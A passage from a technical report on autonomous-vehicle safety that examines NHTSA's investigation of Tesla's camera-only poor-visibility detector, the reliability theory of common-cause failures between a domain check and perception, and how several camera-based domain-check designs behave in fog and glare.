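The estimate gives some indication of the shared cause. If the update changed only software, and Tesla is right about the three incidents, the cameras in those cars had recorded enough evidence of poor visibility for a better detector to use, so the older detector's weakness lay in its training, threshold or timing. The other six incidents are harder to interpret. Glare or fog may have removed the evidence from the image, the updated detector may still have overlooked it, or an earlier alert might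 not have helped. These possibilities call for different remedies, and only the first would rule out any detector that uses the same cameras.

In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had received it. Its concern covers both the original detector and the updated version.

### Why crash reports cannot measure the dependence

The additional crashes do not prove that a single cause made both functions fail, even though both failed in every one, because crashes are a selected sample. Suppose that cars make 10,000 drives in dense fog, that perception makes a dangerous error on 1% of them, and that the detector misses the fog on 10%. Suppose also that a crash happens only when both fail, because a timely alert lets the driver brake.

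There will be about 10 crashes if the failures are independent, and 100 if the detector misses the fog on every drive where perception fails. Either way, an investigator who looks only at the crashes will find that the detector and perception both failed in every one. The two cases differ in crashes per foggy drive, but nobody has published the number of foggy drives. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by weather.

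The evidence for a shared cause therefore comes more from the system's design than from the number of crashes. FSD and, almost certainly, its detector depend on the same cameras, which glare and fog impair. Repeatedly, the warning was missing or late and FSD also lost track of a vehicle. Together, the design and this pattern make a common cause the most plausible explanation, but the public record does not establish one for any individual crash or identify the shared element. A detector with its threshold set high to avoid false alarms could have led to the same reports, even if the images clearly showed the fog.

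### Tesla's case for cameras alone

In a quarterly update for shareholders, Tesla (2025) describes its approach to autonomy as a camera-only architecture with neural networks. Elon Musk, its chief executive, explained the reasons to investors in an April 2025 call, transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*. He contrasted Tesla's general solution with systems that depend on expensive sensors and on precise neighbourhood maps that go out of date. He also said that a Tesla costs a fifth to a quarter as much as a car from Waymo, the robotaxi company, which uses a larger set of sensors. This is a serious argument if cost decides how many cars get the technology, but it does not address what happens in fog.

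His other argument compared the system with people, who drive with eyes and biological neural networks. He said that cameras and digital networks will have "the same strengths and weaknesses". The comparison gives some support to the claim that cameras can be sufficient for driving. It also raises a problem for supervision, because the driver is supposed to take over when the cameras cannot see. If eyes and cameras have the same weaknesses, fog that defeats the system also impairs the driver. However, people usually know when they are in fog and can slow down, and NHTSA is asking whether Tesla's system can do the same.

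Musk has also argued that radar can make a car less safe. In messages to Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, he conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. He wrote that ordinary radar "actually reduces signal/noise". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes these messages and disputes his claim that high-resolution radar did not exist.

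The worry about noise is reasonable. If radar indicates an obstacle and the cameras show an empty road, the software has to choose between them, and a wrong choice means a collision or needless braking. But this worry applies to sensors used for driving decisions. A domain check could treat the disagreement as a reason to alert the driver, though this would cause some false alarms. So even if Musk was right to remove radar from task perception, it would not follow that the check should rely on cameras alone. This does not establish whether radar would have helped in these nine crashes.

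### The claim about photon counting

Tesla's most specific answer to the glare problem is a capability it calls direct photon counting. According to NHTSA, Tesla said on the same April 2025 call that this capability eliminates camera degradation in glare. *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, from the investor newsletter investanswers, summarised the claim as also covering fog and complete darkness. NHTSA's account mentions only glare, and the newsletter is a weak source for what Tesla promised.

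The name suggests that Tesla's networks use the image sensor's raw signal and bypass the image signal processor. If so, the method could preserve differences in brightness that ordinary processing discards, which would help when a dark road lies beneath a bright sky. It could not recover information already lost to saturation or fog. "Eliminates" is therefore a strong claim, and NHTSA has asked for a technical description and test results.

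The agency also wants to know whether Tesla adjusted the detector's thresholds because of photon counting. This is relevant to shared causes because a change that makes glare less visible in the images may help perception to find a car, but may also remove the washed-out look that the detector used to recognise glare. The detector would then need new tests, even if its own code had not changed.

### The information request of July 2026

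On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. Eight of them deal most directly with the detector and how it relates to perception. The due dates in the table include an extension the agency granted in August.

| Request | What NHTSA wants from Tesla | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | How photon counting works, which cars have it, and its test results | 23 September |
| 4 | Communications, tests and data behind the "Radar Saves Us" document | 23 September |
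| 7 | Conditions the system recognises, conditions it cannot recognise, and the time it takes to detect them and alert the driver | 12 August |
| 8 | Detection and classification distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | 12 August |
| 9 | Video, alerts, speed and software version for each relevant crash | 23 September |
| 14 | Reasons for changing the "FSD Degraded" alert | 12 August |
| 15 | Training data, thresholds and error counts for the older Vision Failsafe and the newer Vision Failsafe Ranker | 12 August |
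| 16 | Changes made to reduce false detections and needless braking, with their side effects | 23 September |

The times in request 7 rightly start when an obscurity first comes into view, because a detector with a perfect detection rate can still respond too late to help. In a hypothetical case, a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second. If the system takes two seconds to recognise a fog bank and another second to issue an alert, and the driver takes three seconds to start braking, the car covers 180 metres before it begins to slow. If the edge of the fog was visible from 150 metres, braking begins 30 metres inside it.

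In requests 15 and 16, NHTSA asks for four counts for each Vision Failsafe version: poor visibility recognised, poor visibility missed, good visibility accepted, and good visibility wrongly rejected. Together these show the balance between missed conditions and false alarms, which a single accuracy figure would hide. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 foggy clips and 9,000 clear ones, a detector set to a sensitive threshold misses 50 foggy clips and rejects 900 clear ones. At a less sensitive threshold, it misses 200 and rejects 90. Accuracy rises from 90.5% to 97.1%, but the detector misses four times as many foggy clips.

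A company whose customers complain about needless braking could make such a change in good faith, considering it an improvement. In Request 16, NHTSA therefore asks whether updates since April 2023 that reduced false detections also changed the rate of missed detections. NHTSA has not alleged that Tesla accepted more missed detections in exchange for fewer false ones.

Even complete answers to requests 8 and 15 would show only how far the perception system can see in fog and how often the detector recognises fog. Measuring the dependence between them also requires knowing how often both fail on the same drive. The test results that Tesla has to supply under other requests might show this, if its engineers recorded both outcomes for the same clips.

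Request 14 concerns what happens after a correct detection. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks for the reasons and for any studies of the effect on drivers. A driver who is looking away could miss a silent yellow message, which would make the detection useless. NHTSA also lists 15 public statements, including Tesla's claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each is accurate and consistent with what the system can do. A driver who believes that claim has less reason to take over when the road is no longer visible.

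Earlier in the investigation, Tesla submitted an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception, but the July letter does not reveal its contents. Electrek infers that it almost certainly contains evidence that radar catches situations cameras miss. That may be right, but the title is weak evidence because it would equally fit a proposal that Tesla's engineers tested and rejected.

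The answers also matter for driverless cars, which have no driver to notice fog that the detector misses. In *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), NHTSA asked about Tesla's plans for a driverless system based on FSD. Singh reports in *NHTSA Probes Tesla’s Robotaxi Plans; Seeks Answers on FSD in Poor Weather* that the questions centred on rain, fog and sun glare.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 5 August the company asked for more time on eight requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those to 23 September. They include the requests on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the crash data and the false alarms. Neither set of answers appears to be public. Some of the material may never be, since Tesla asked for confidential treatment of marked parts of its first response (*Request for Confidential Treatment*,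 2024). A Digital Trends timeline from October 2026 lists no step in the case after the upgrade in March.

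## Calculating how often both fail together

A designer who knows how often a check and perception each fail in each kind of weather can calculate how strongly the check's failures depend on those of perception. Crash reports cannot show this dependence. The method of calculation comes from research in the 1980s, when engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams would rarely fail on the same input.

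### The covariance formula

Consider only the drives on which the truck has left its ODD. On each one the truck meets some condition, meaning a combination of weather, light and road. Let $a$ be the probability that task perception makes a dangerous error in a given condition, and $b$ the probability that the check misses the exit in the same condition. Suppose for now that, once the condition is fixed, a failure of one function makes a failure of the other no more likely. Both then fail with probability $ab$ in that condition. Averaging over all conditions, weighted by how often the truck meets them, gives

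$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[ab] = E[a]\,E[b] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b),$$

where $E$ is the weighted average. The last step is the definition of covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(a,b) = E[ab] - E[a]E[b]$. The covariance is positive if $a$ and $b$ tend to be high in the same conditions, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. Anyone who multiplies the two overall failure rates calculates $E[a]E[b]$ and leaves the covariance out.

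Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the idea with two emergency cooling pumps. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on pumps, so the other is now more likely to fail too. In the truck's case, a perception failure is evidence of bad conditions, and the probability that the check has also failed rises to

$$P(\text{check misses} \mid \text{perception fails}) = E[b] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}{E[a]}.$$

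### Why separately built channels fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered all the programmers who might write a program to a given specification. They defined $\theta(x)$ as the proportion whose program would fail on input $x$. If two programmers are picked at random and work independently, their programs both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over the inputs that occur in practice, the joint failure rate is $E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$. The first term is the rate that independent failures would give, and the variance is positive unless all these inputs are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee therefore proved that programs written independently fail independently only in that case.

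Some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood's example is an aircraft landing in severe wind shear, which gives a programmer more chances to make a mistake than level flight in perfect conditions. For the truck, two teams with no contact would both have few training images of low sun in fog, and both their systems would have to detect a pale car against a pale background.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 versions of a program, all written by AI coding agents, on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Using different agents, models or programming languages did not reliably make the versions behave differently.

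Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to forced diversity, where teams have to work in different ways, for example with different languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own hard inputs, and the variance becomes a covariance. If the covariance is negative, the pair fails together less often than independence would predict. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies this model to neural networks. However, Littlewood thought a positive covariance was more likely in practice, and *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) describes the experimental evidence on forced diversity as scarce.

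A domain check and a perception system do different jobs, so $a$ and $b$ are not identical functions of the weather. A designer can therefore look for a check whose difficult conditions are easy for the perception system.

### Ordinary fog and low sun in fog

Suppose 80% of the truck's drives outside its ODD are in ordinary fog and 20% are in fog with a low sun. In ordinary fog, perception and the camera-based check each fail on 1% of drives. With a low sun, perception fails on 40% and the check on 50%. The table also includes a replacement check that has the same average miss rate but is worse in ordinary fog and much better in low sun.

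| | Ordinary fog | Low sun in fog | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of drives outside the ODD | 80% | 20% | |
| Perception makes a dangerous error | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.088 |
| Camera check misses the exit | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.108 |
| Perception and camera check both fail | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Replacement check misses the exit | 0.1325 | 0.01 | 0.108 |
| Perception and replacement check both fail | 0.0013 | 0.004 | 0.0019 |

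Multiplying the average miss rates of perception and the camera check gives $0.088 \times 0.108 = 0.0095$. The true joint rate is 0.040, about four times as high, because the covariance adds 0.031. Almost all of the covariance comes from low sun. When perception fails, the camera check also fails about 46% of the time, compared with 11% on average.

With the replacement check, the joint failure rate falls to 0.0019, a fifth of the rate expected if the failures were independent and less than a twentieth of the camera check's rate. A purchaser who compared only average miss rates would have no reason to prefer either check, and one who considered only ordinary fog, the more common condition, would choose the camera check despite its higher joint failure rate.

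The error from multiplying also depends on where the truck drives. If low sun occurred on 5% of the drives instead of 20%, the joint rate with the camera check would fall to 0.010, but it would be ten times the product of the averages instead of four times. A ratio that engineers measure in one region therefore may not hold in another, even with the same truck and software.

An update can also change the joint rate, and may raise it even when the average miss rate falls. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, retrained a network that detects attacks in computer traffic. Its accuracy on 170,603 test items rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it got 784 items wrong that it had previously got right. Something similar could happen to the camera check. Suppose retraining cuts its miss rate in ordinary fog from 0.01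 to 0.001 but raises it in low sun from 0.50 to 0.52. Its average miss rate would fall from 0.108 to 0.105, but the joint rate would rise from 0.040 to 0.042.

### Conditions that are too broad

The calculation assumed that the two failures are independent within "low sun in fog". This is doubtful if the condition covers very different drives. Suppose the windscreen is dirty on half of them. Perception fails on 70% of the drives with a dirty windscreen and the check fails on 90%, while each fails on 10% of the drives with a clean one. The average failure rates are still 40% and 50%, but both fail together on 32% of these drives instead of 20%. This raises the overall joint rate from 0.040 to 0.064.

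Engineers can deal with this by splitting the condition, here into clean and dirty windscreens, and applying the formula again. If two networks read the same camera, though, there may be no natural point at which to stop splitting, because each network gives a fixed output for a given image and whatever makes one image harder than another may affect both. In that case it is safer to count joint failures directly within each condition than to multiply the networks' separate failure rates.

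Eckhardt and Lee's result is also an average over versions drawn at random from all those that teams might have written. A truck manufacturer installs one particular check alongside one particular perception system, and that pair could do much better or worse than the average. Littlewood points to an experiment in which many of 27 program versions shared faults, so the reliability of a three-version system depended heavily on which three were used.

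### Correlation and the beta factor

Engineers often want to express the dependence as a single number. If two channels each fail with probability $p$, and $r$ is the correlation between their failures, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + r\,p\,(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.001$, independent channels fail together once in a million drives. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to about 101 in a million, and a correlation of 0.6 to about 600. Even the correlation of 0.1, which many people would call weak, makes joint failure about a hundred times as frequent, so the second channel cuts the failure rate by a factor of about ten instead of a thousand.

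When $p$ is small, the joint rate is close to $rp$. Halving each channel's failure rate then only halves the joint rate, whereas it would quarter the joint rate if the channels failed independently. Beyond some point, work on what the channels share reduces the joint rate more than further work on either channel.

Bloomfield and colleagues report that in experiments with diverse software, a pair of programs failed on average one or two orders of magnitude less often than a single program. At $p = 0.001$, these reductions correspond to correlations of about 0.1 and 0.009, respectively. Adding a second program therefore helped considerably, but far less than it would have if failures were independent. These figures are not an estimate for the truck, because the programs tested did not sense fog through a shared windscreen.

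For channels with unequal failure rates $p$ and $q$, the extra term is $r\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$, which gives a correlation of 0.35 in the two-condition example. Like the covariance, this number depends on the mix of weather. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one coefficient could capture dependence that varies with the input. The coefficient is convenient for summarizing a set of measurements, but it is a poor basis for predicting how often both channels will fail together in other weather.

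The beta-factor model, common in hardware reliability, makes a similar simplification. The factor $\beta$ is the probability that, when one channel fails, a common cause has made the other fail too. For two equal channels, the joint rate is roughly $\beta p + (1-\beta)^2p^2$. Littlewood cites earlier work that found data for $\beta$ values between 0.07 and 0.4. That work considered a three-component system that fails if two components fail and must do so on fewer than one demand in a thousand. If the components failed independently, a failure probability of 0.018 for each would suffice, but with realistic common causes it has to be below 0.005. The model's weakness is that it assumes $\beta$ stays constant as engineers improve the channels. If they mostly remove faults that affect a single channel, a larger share of the remaining faults is common to both, and $\beta$ rises. This could happen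 when a network is retrained on clean daytime images.

### When the dependence is unknown

If nobody has measured the dependence, there is still a limit on how bad it can be. Both functions cannot fail more often than either does, so

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le \min(p, q),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the two failure probabilities. In the example the limit is 0.088, perception's own failure rate. The truck would reach this limit if the check missed the exit every time perception failed. Without further evidence, then, the camera check earns no credit at all.

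A better check lowers the maximum rate at which both can fail together. If the check misses 0.5% of exits from the ODD, the joint failure rate is at most 0.5% of exits, however strongly its failures correlate with those of perception. The miss rate has to be measured on drives outside the ODD, in the mix of conditions that the truck will meet there.

Engineers can tighten the limit by applying it separately in each condition. With the replacement check, the smaller of the two failure probabilities is 0.01 in both conditions: perception's in ordinary fog and the check's in low sun. The joint rate therefore cannot exceed 0.010, about a ninth of the limit from the averages. This result does not assume independence, even within a condition. For the camera check, the same method does not tighten the limit, because perception's failure rate is no higher than the check's in either condition.

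Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that assessors cannot assume that failures are independent and must estimate how dependent they are, which is hard. Limits by condition are a useful fallback when that estimate is missing.

### The argument from approximate independence

Some of the best-known safety arguments for automated vehicles multiply failure rates. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, set a target of one safety-critical sensing mistake in $10^9$ hours. Testing a whole system to that level would take about $10^9$ hours of driving data. They propose three subsystems, each based on a different technology, that vote on whether the situation is dangerous.

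The calculation assumes one-sided $c$-approximate independence, a weaker condition than full independence, under which the probability that any two subsystems fail together is at most $c$ times the product of their separate failure probabilities. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most $p$, the majority misses it with probability at most $3cp^2$. "Ghosts", dangers that do not exist, add the same amount to the bound, for a total of $6cp^2$. With $p$ around $10^{-5}$ and a small $c$, this meets the target, and developers can test each subsystem separately on about $10^5$ hours of data.

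The joint rate depends on $c$, for which they give no value. Since the joint rate can be as high as $p$, $c$ can be as high as $1/p$, or 100,000 here. Suppose the vehicle meets a rare kind of fog in one hour out of 100,000. During those hours, the camera and the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, each have an independent 50% chance of missing a danger. Fog then adds only $5 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour to each subsystem's miss rate, so both could pass their separate tests. But they fail together at a rate of $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, 2,500 times the target, and outvote a radar that detected the danger. This makes $c$ at least 25,000. A 100,000-hour test would have a 37% chance of including none of this fog.

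Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that such cases should be rare. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, whereas cameras are not misled by those objects but work poorly in bad weather. They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argue that the camera misses objects while the lidar detects "ghosts", objects that aren't there, because its light reflects off particles in the air. Since they count misses and ghosts separately, these errors do not coincide.

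The point about radar is strong, but the one about lidar holds only when fog produces ghosts without hiding real objects. Lidar light travels out and back through the fog, so the returns from a distant dark car can fade along with the camera's view of it. If both sensors miss the car, separating misses from ghosts gives no protection.

They also consider heavy fog. A subsystem that the fog affects, such as the lidar, can flag high speed as dangerous, and the vehicle will slow down, which would reduce the harm considerably. But the subsystem has to detect that fog has affected it, which is the job of a domain check. The claim that fog will not cause joint failures therefore depends on detecting the fog. If the lidar's warning fails in the same fog as its object detection, the vehicle keeps its speed.

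### Intel's two-channel argument

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), written for Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, proposes one channel that can drive with cameras alone and another that can drive with radar and lidar. Weast treats the two channels as independent and multiplies their failure rates, so if each has a relevant failure once in $10^4$ hours, both fail together once in $10^8$ hours. This is better than his goal of once in $10^7$ hours. A fleet of 100 vehicles could demonstrate the $10^4$-hour figure for a single channel in a few months.

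His reason for separating the channels is sound. If a vehicle fuses all its sensors into one picture, mud on a camera lens or a metal plate that disrupts the radar can spoil the whole picture. With two complete channels, the unaffected one can still drive the vehicle. Mud on a lens doesn't affect the radar, so multiplying the channels' failure probabilities may be reasonable for causes of this kind.

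Fog lies in front of every sensor, so it can make both channels fail together. Suppose one failure in ten of each channel happens in weather that defeats both. The joint rate is then about $10^{-5}$ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours, which is a thousand times the rate found by multiplying the two channels' failure rates. To meet the goal of one joint failure per $10^7$ hours, the channels would have to share fewer than one failure in a thousand. Demonstrating that takes far more data than testing either channel alone.

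Weast argues that a system designed around three sensor types probably cannot interpret the road when one of them drops out. The same could apply to the second channel, which is designed around radar and lidar. If fog disables the lidar and the channel cannot drive on radar alone, the fog disables both channels even though the radar still works. The argument would be much stronger if the designers had shown that radar alone can bring the vehicle to a safe stop.

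The multiplication also assumes a time window. Squaring an hourly failure rate gives the chance that both channels fail within the same hour. If each failure lasted only a second, the two would overlap far less often. Fog can last all morning, so a longer window suits it better, but that window also gives both channels more time to fail.

Engineers can correct these arguments and keep much of their value by multiplying the failure rates within each condition, where independence is more plausible, and then averaging the products across conditions. In clear weather, the joint failure rate may well be close to what Intel and Mobileye expect, and any large joint rate will appear in the conditions that cause it.

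### The joint rate in the total risk

Suppose that engineers have proved the truck safe inside its ODD. Its total accident rate per hour is

$$R = R_{\text{in}} + u\,(hJ + s),$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is the risk that remains inside the ODD, $u$ is the number of exits per hour, and $J$ is the probability of joint failure on an exit. The factor $h$ is the probability that a joint failure leads to an accident, and $s$ covers all other accidents outside the ODD, such as a collision during a correct stop. A perfect proof makes $R_{\text{in}}$ zero and leaves the rest untouched.

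If the truck leaves its ODD once in 1,000 hours and one joint failure in 100 leads to an accident, the joint term with the camera check is $0.001 \times 0.01 \times 0.040 = 4 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. Assuming independence gives $0.95 \times 10^{-7}$. If the safety case allows $10^{-7}$ for this kind of accident, the truck appears to pass under the independence assumption, but its actual rate is four times the limit. With the replacement check, the rate is $0.19 \times 10^{-7}$, well within the limit.

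The factor $h$ can also depend on the weather. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models an accident as a road hazard combined with the vehicle's failure to deal with it, and lists weather among the causes of hazards. Traffic ahead may brake hard more often in low sun, when the truck is least able to notice. If $h$ is 0.005 in ordinary fog and 0.03 in low sun, its average is still 0.01, but the joint term triples to $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$. The calculation must then use the average of $hab$ over the conditions, not the average of $h$ times the average of $ab$.

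### A proof that states its assumption

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) shows what a proof of this kind can cover. It describes a vehicle with a machine-learning layer that drives and a simpler, verifiable safety layer. The safety layer uses lidar and a geometric algorithm guaranteed to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. If the learning layer misses a critical obstacle, the safety layer brakes.

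An earlier version of the design braked for obstacles in any lane. The new version lets the safety layer use the learning layer's lane detection, so it can respond more gently to obstacles in neighbouring lanes. Safety engineers normally forbid a verified layer to rely on an unverified one. Bansal and colleagues prove that using lane detection this way is safe if it is independent of obstacle detection and only obstacle detection has failed.

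The paper defines independence using a graph of the software, with an arrow from one function to another wherever a fault in the first can spread to the second. Two functions are independent if no path along the arrows leads from either to the other. This definition rules out cascading failures but not common-cause failures. Lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor inputs, as the paper acknowledges, so glare could disrupt both even if they count as independent.

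The paper also calculates the probability of a faulty driving decision when both functions have failed. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane fault reaches the driving decision directly, $f_2$ the same for an obstacle fault, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane fault spoils the safety layer. The driving decision is then faulty with probability $f_1 + f_2f_3 - f_1f_2f_3$, compared with $f_1$ in the earlier design. If all three are 0.5, the probability is 62.5%, compared with 50% in the earlier design and 75% without a safety layer. Bansal and colleagues accept the increase over the earlier design because neither design guarantees safety in this case. They compare correct lane detection to working brakes, which every such proof assumes. The comparison is fair in clear weather but weaker in fog, which can hide the lane markings along with the obstacle without affecting the brakes.

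The proof is easier to judge than the two arguments that multiply failure rates, because its assumptions are listed and numbered. It assumes, among other things, that the safety layer operates within its valid domain, that all sensors measure correctly, and that lane detection is correct in the scenarios tested. The simulated driving tests were in clear daylight. To use the design in fog, engineers would need a domain check for the first of these assumptions. They would also have to add the shared sensors and the air to the graph, with arrows to both kinds of detection, and measure how often both fail together in each condition.

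## Domain checks that read the same camera

The cheapest way to check for fog, rain or glare is to run more software on the images that task perception already uses. In all five main designs, the check and perception receive light through the same air, windscreen and lens, and usually depend on the same exposure control and image signal processor. The designs differ in what else the check shares with perception, and in what could make it report "inside" while the image gets worse.

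| Design | What it measures | What it shares beyond the camera | How it can miss an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather or visibility classifier | Which weather label, or which optical range, fits the image best | Often the backbone network and the labelled images | Dense fog gets the label for an overcast sky |
| Out-of-distribution detector | How unusual the image is compared with the training images | Usually the training images | The training images include fog, or the measured properties hardly change |
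| Perception's own uncertainty | How confident the network is about the objects it found | The whole network | A missed object has no confidence score |
| Image reconstruction | How accurately a second network can redraw the image | Usually the training images | An image with little detail is easy to redraw |
| Vision-language model | Which conditions from a written list the model names | Little, unless the same model also drives | The model names a plausible but wrong condition |

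### Weather and visibility classifiers

A classifier is the most direct design. People label a large set of images with the weather, and developers train a network to score each label for a new image. The network converts the scores $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

which makes them add up to one. If a foggy image scores 2 for "overcast", 1 for "fog" and 0 for "clear", the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. A check that goes by the most probable label then reports "inside".

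The network has to divide 100% probability among the labels it was trained on, even when the image shows almost nothing. Developers can add a label for unusable images. They can also make the check report "outside" whenever the probability of fog exceeds, say, 10%, which would catch this image but cause more false alarms on grey days. Neither remedy helps if dense fog looks so much like an overcast sky that the network assigns fog a very low probability.

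A network that estimates the optical range in metres has a similar weakness. If its training images stop at light mist, its estimate for dense fog is an extrapolation, and nothing ensures that the estimate keeps falling as the fog thickens.

### Out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike those a network was trained on. Its main attraction is that developers don't need examples of every kind of bad weather.

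The landing study by Dario and colleagues includes a simple domain check. They computed the brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edge detail for each training image, then worked out the usual range of each property. At runtime, the check rejects an image if any of the four falls outside its range, without using the network that finds the runway.

They compared this image-statistics check with one that uses values from inside the runway detector. For every runway that the detector located correctly in training, they recorded the values in the last layer before the output. This feature check rejects an image if a detection produces values outside the recorded ranges. The table shows the percentage of artificially degraded images that each check rejected, calculated from their results.

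| Test images | Detector wrong | Image statistics: all images rejected | Image statistics: detector's errors rejected | Features: all images rejected | Features: detector's errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 19% | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Light fog | 24% | 40% | 37% | 13% | 21% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 79% | 76% | 14% | 22% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% | 96% | 17% | 27% |
| Light frosted blur | 27% | 20% | 19% | 14% | 18% |
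| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 16% | 17% | 16% |
| Heavy frosted blur | 41% | 72% | 70% | 19% | 20% |

Fog is outside the ODD in this study, so a perfect domain check would reject every foggy image. The image-statistics check missed 60% of the images in light fog but only 5% in heavy fog. Unlike the hypothetical truck's visibility network, it became more likely to reject images as the fog thickened. It also rejected 19% of the original images, although some of those were outside the ODD because of the aircraft's position.

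Frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, gave a worse result. Between the light and medium levels, the share of images the detector got wrong rose from 27% to 39%, but the check did not reject more images. At the medium level, it rejected 16% of the images the detector got wrong and 22% of those it got right, so it was slightly less likely to reject an image when the detector had failed. Drops or grease on a truck's windscreen could plausibly have a similar effect.

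The study provides little evidence about glare. One of its tests brightened the whole image, and the image-statistics check rejected every image at the strongest level. When the sun is low, the saturated and darkened parts of the image may cancel out, so the average brightness stays within its usual range even though the road is no longer visible. Measuring the four properties separately in each region of the image would be a sensible improvement.

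An out-of-distribution detector also depends on what its developers counted as normal. In the landing dataset, 7,868 of the 12,212 training images lay within the approach cone that the ODD allows. Dario and colleagues removed the others before training so that the training data would match the ODD. A truck developer could instead add foggy images to make perception more robust. A detector built from the same images would then accept fog that the ODD excludes. The developer can avoid this by building the detector from a separate set that contains only images within the ODD.

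### The perception network's own uncertainty

Object detectors already attach a confidence score to each object they find, so a check could report "outside" when these scores fall. More elaborate checks run several networks, or run one network several times with random parts switched off, and measure how much the answers differ. These checks share more with perception than any other design because they work from its output.

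A missed object has no confidence score, so it can't lower the average. Suppose the truck's detector finds three cars in clear air with confidences of 0.92, 0.81 and 0.76, an average of 0.83. In fog, the scores for the two more distant cars fall to 0.60 and 0.45. Detectors discard detections that score below a cut-off, which was 0.695 in the landing study. With that cut-off, the truck's detector would report only the nearest car. If that car now scores 0.88, the average has risen even though the detector has missed two of the three cars. If it misses the third car as well, there are no scores to average and the road appears empty.

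The feature check in the landing study has the same weakness, because it examines only the runways the detector has found. In heavy fog it caught 27% of the detector's errors, compared with 96% for image statistics. Dario and colleagues explain that a check tied to the detector is more sensitive to whatever disturbs the detector. Missed runways probably contributed to the low rate, but the published rates don't separate them from runways the detector put in the wrong place. A pilot's system could at least treat a missing runway as suspicious, since every test image contained one, but a truck's system couldn't treat an empty stretch of motorway the same way, because empty stretches are normal.

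*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021), an earlier benchmark, supports the same conclusion. It tested three checks on a small network that classified either German traffic signs or everyday images such as dogs and cars. One check used the network's confidence and another its internal activations. Each was scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a check that is always right, 0 for guessing and −1 for always wrong. In intense artificial fog, these two checks scored between −0.01 and 0 on both image sets. Each score reflects a single threshold, which the researchers had to choose themselves for the confidence check, so a different threshold might have scored better.

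Networks that classify every pixel produce confidence scores even where they miss an object. But a car hidden by fog appears as a patch of grey pixels, which the network may classify as road or sky with high confidence.

### Image reconstruction

A reconstruction check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then redraws the image from that code. Developers train it on normal driving. The check compares each of the $n$ pixel values $x_i$ with the redrawn value $\hat{x}_i$ and reports "outside" if the error

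$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

is too large. *DeepGuard* (2021) applies this idea to a system that learned to steer from camera images, on the premise that the error rises in conditions the autoencoder has not met before.

Fog affects this error in two opposite ways. The grey veil is unfamiliar, which tends to raise the error. But fog also removes fine detail, the part of an image that autoencoders redraw least accurately. In the simplest case, when a scene fades, the autoencoder's redrawing fades in the same proportion. If a fraction $c$ of the contrast remains, the error then falls to $c^2$ times its value in clear air. At 60 metres in the truck's fog bank, 11% of the contrast remains, so the error there would fall to about 1% of its clear-air value. The check would rate the foggy image as more normal than a clear one, unless the unfamiliar grey added enough error to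 offset the drop.

The experiments had mixed results. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019) trained an autoencoder on 8,413 motorway images and tested it on 787 others, with and without artificial fog. Its anomaly score completely separated the foggy images from the clear ones. The score also reflects how unusual the compressed code is, which may have helped.

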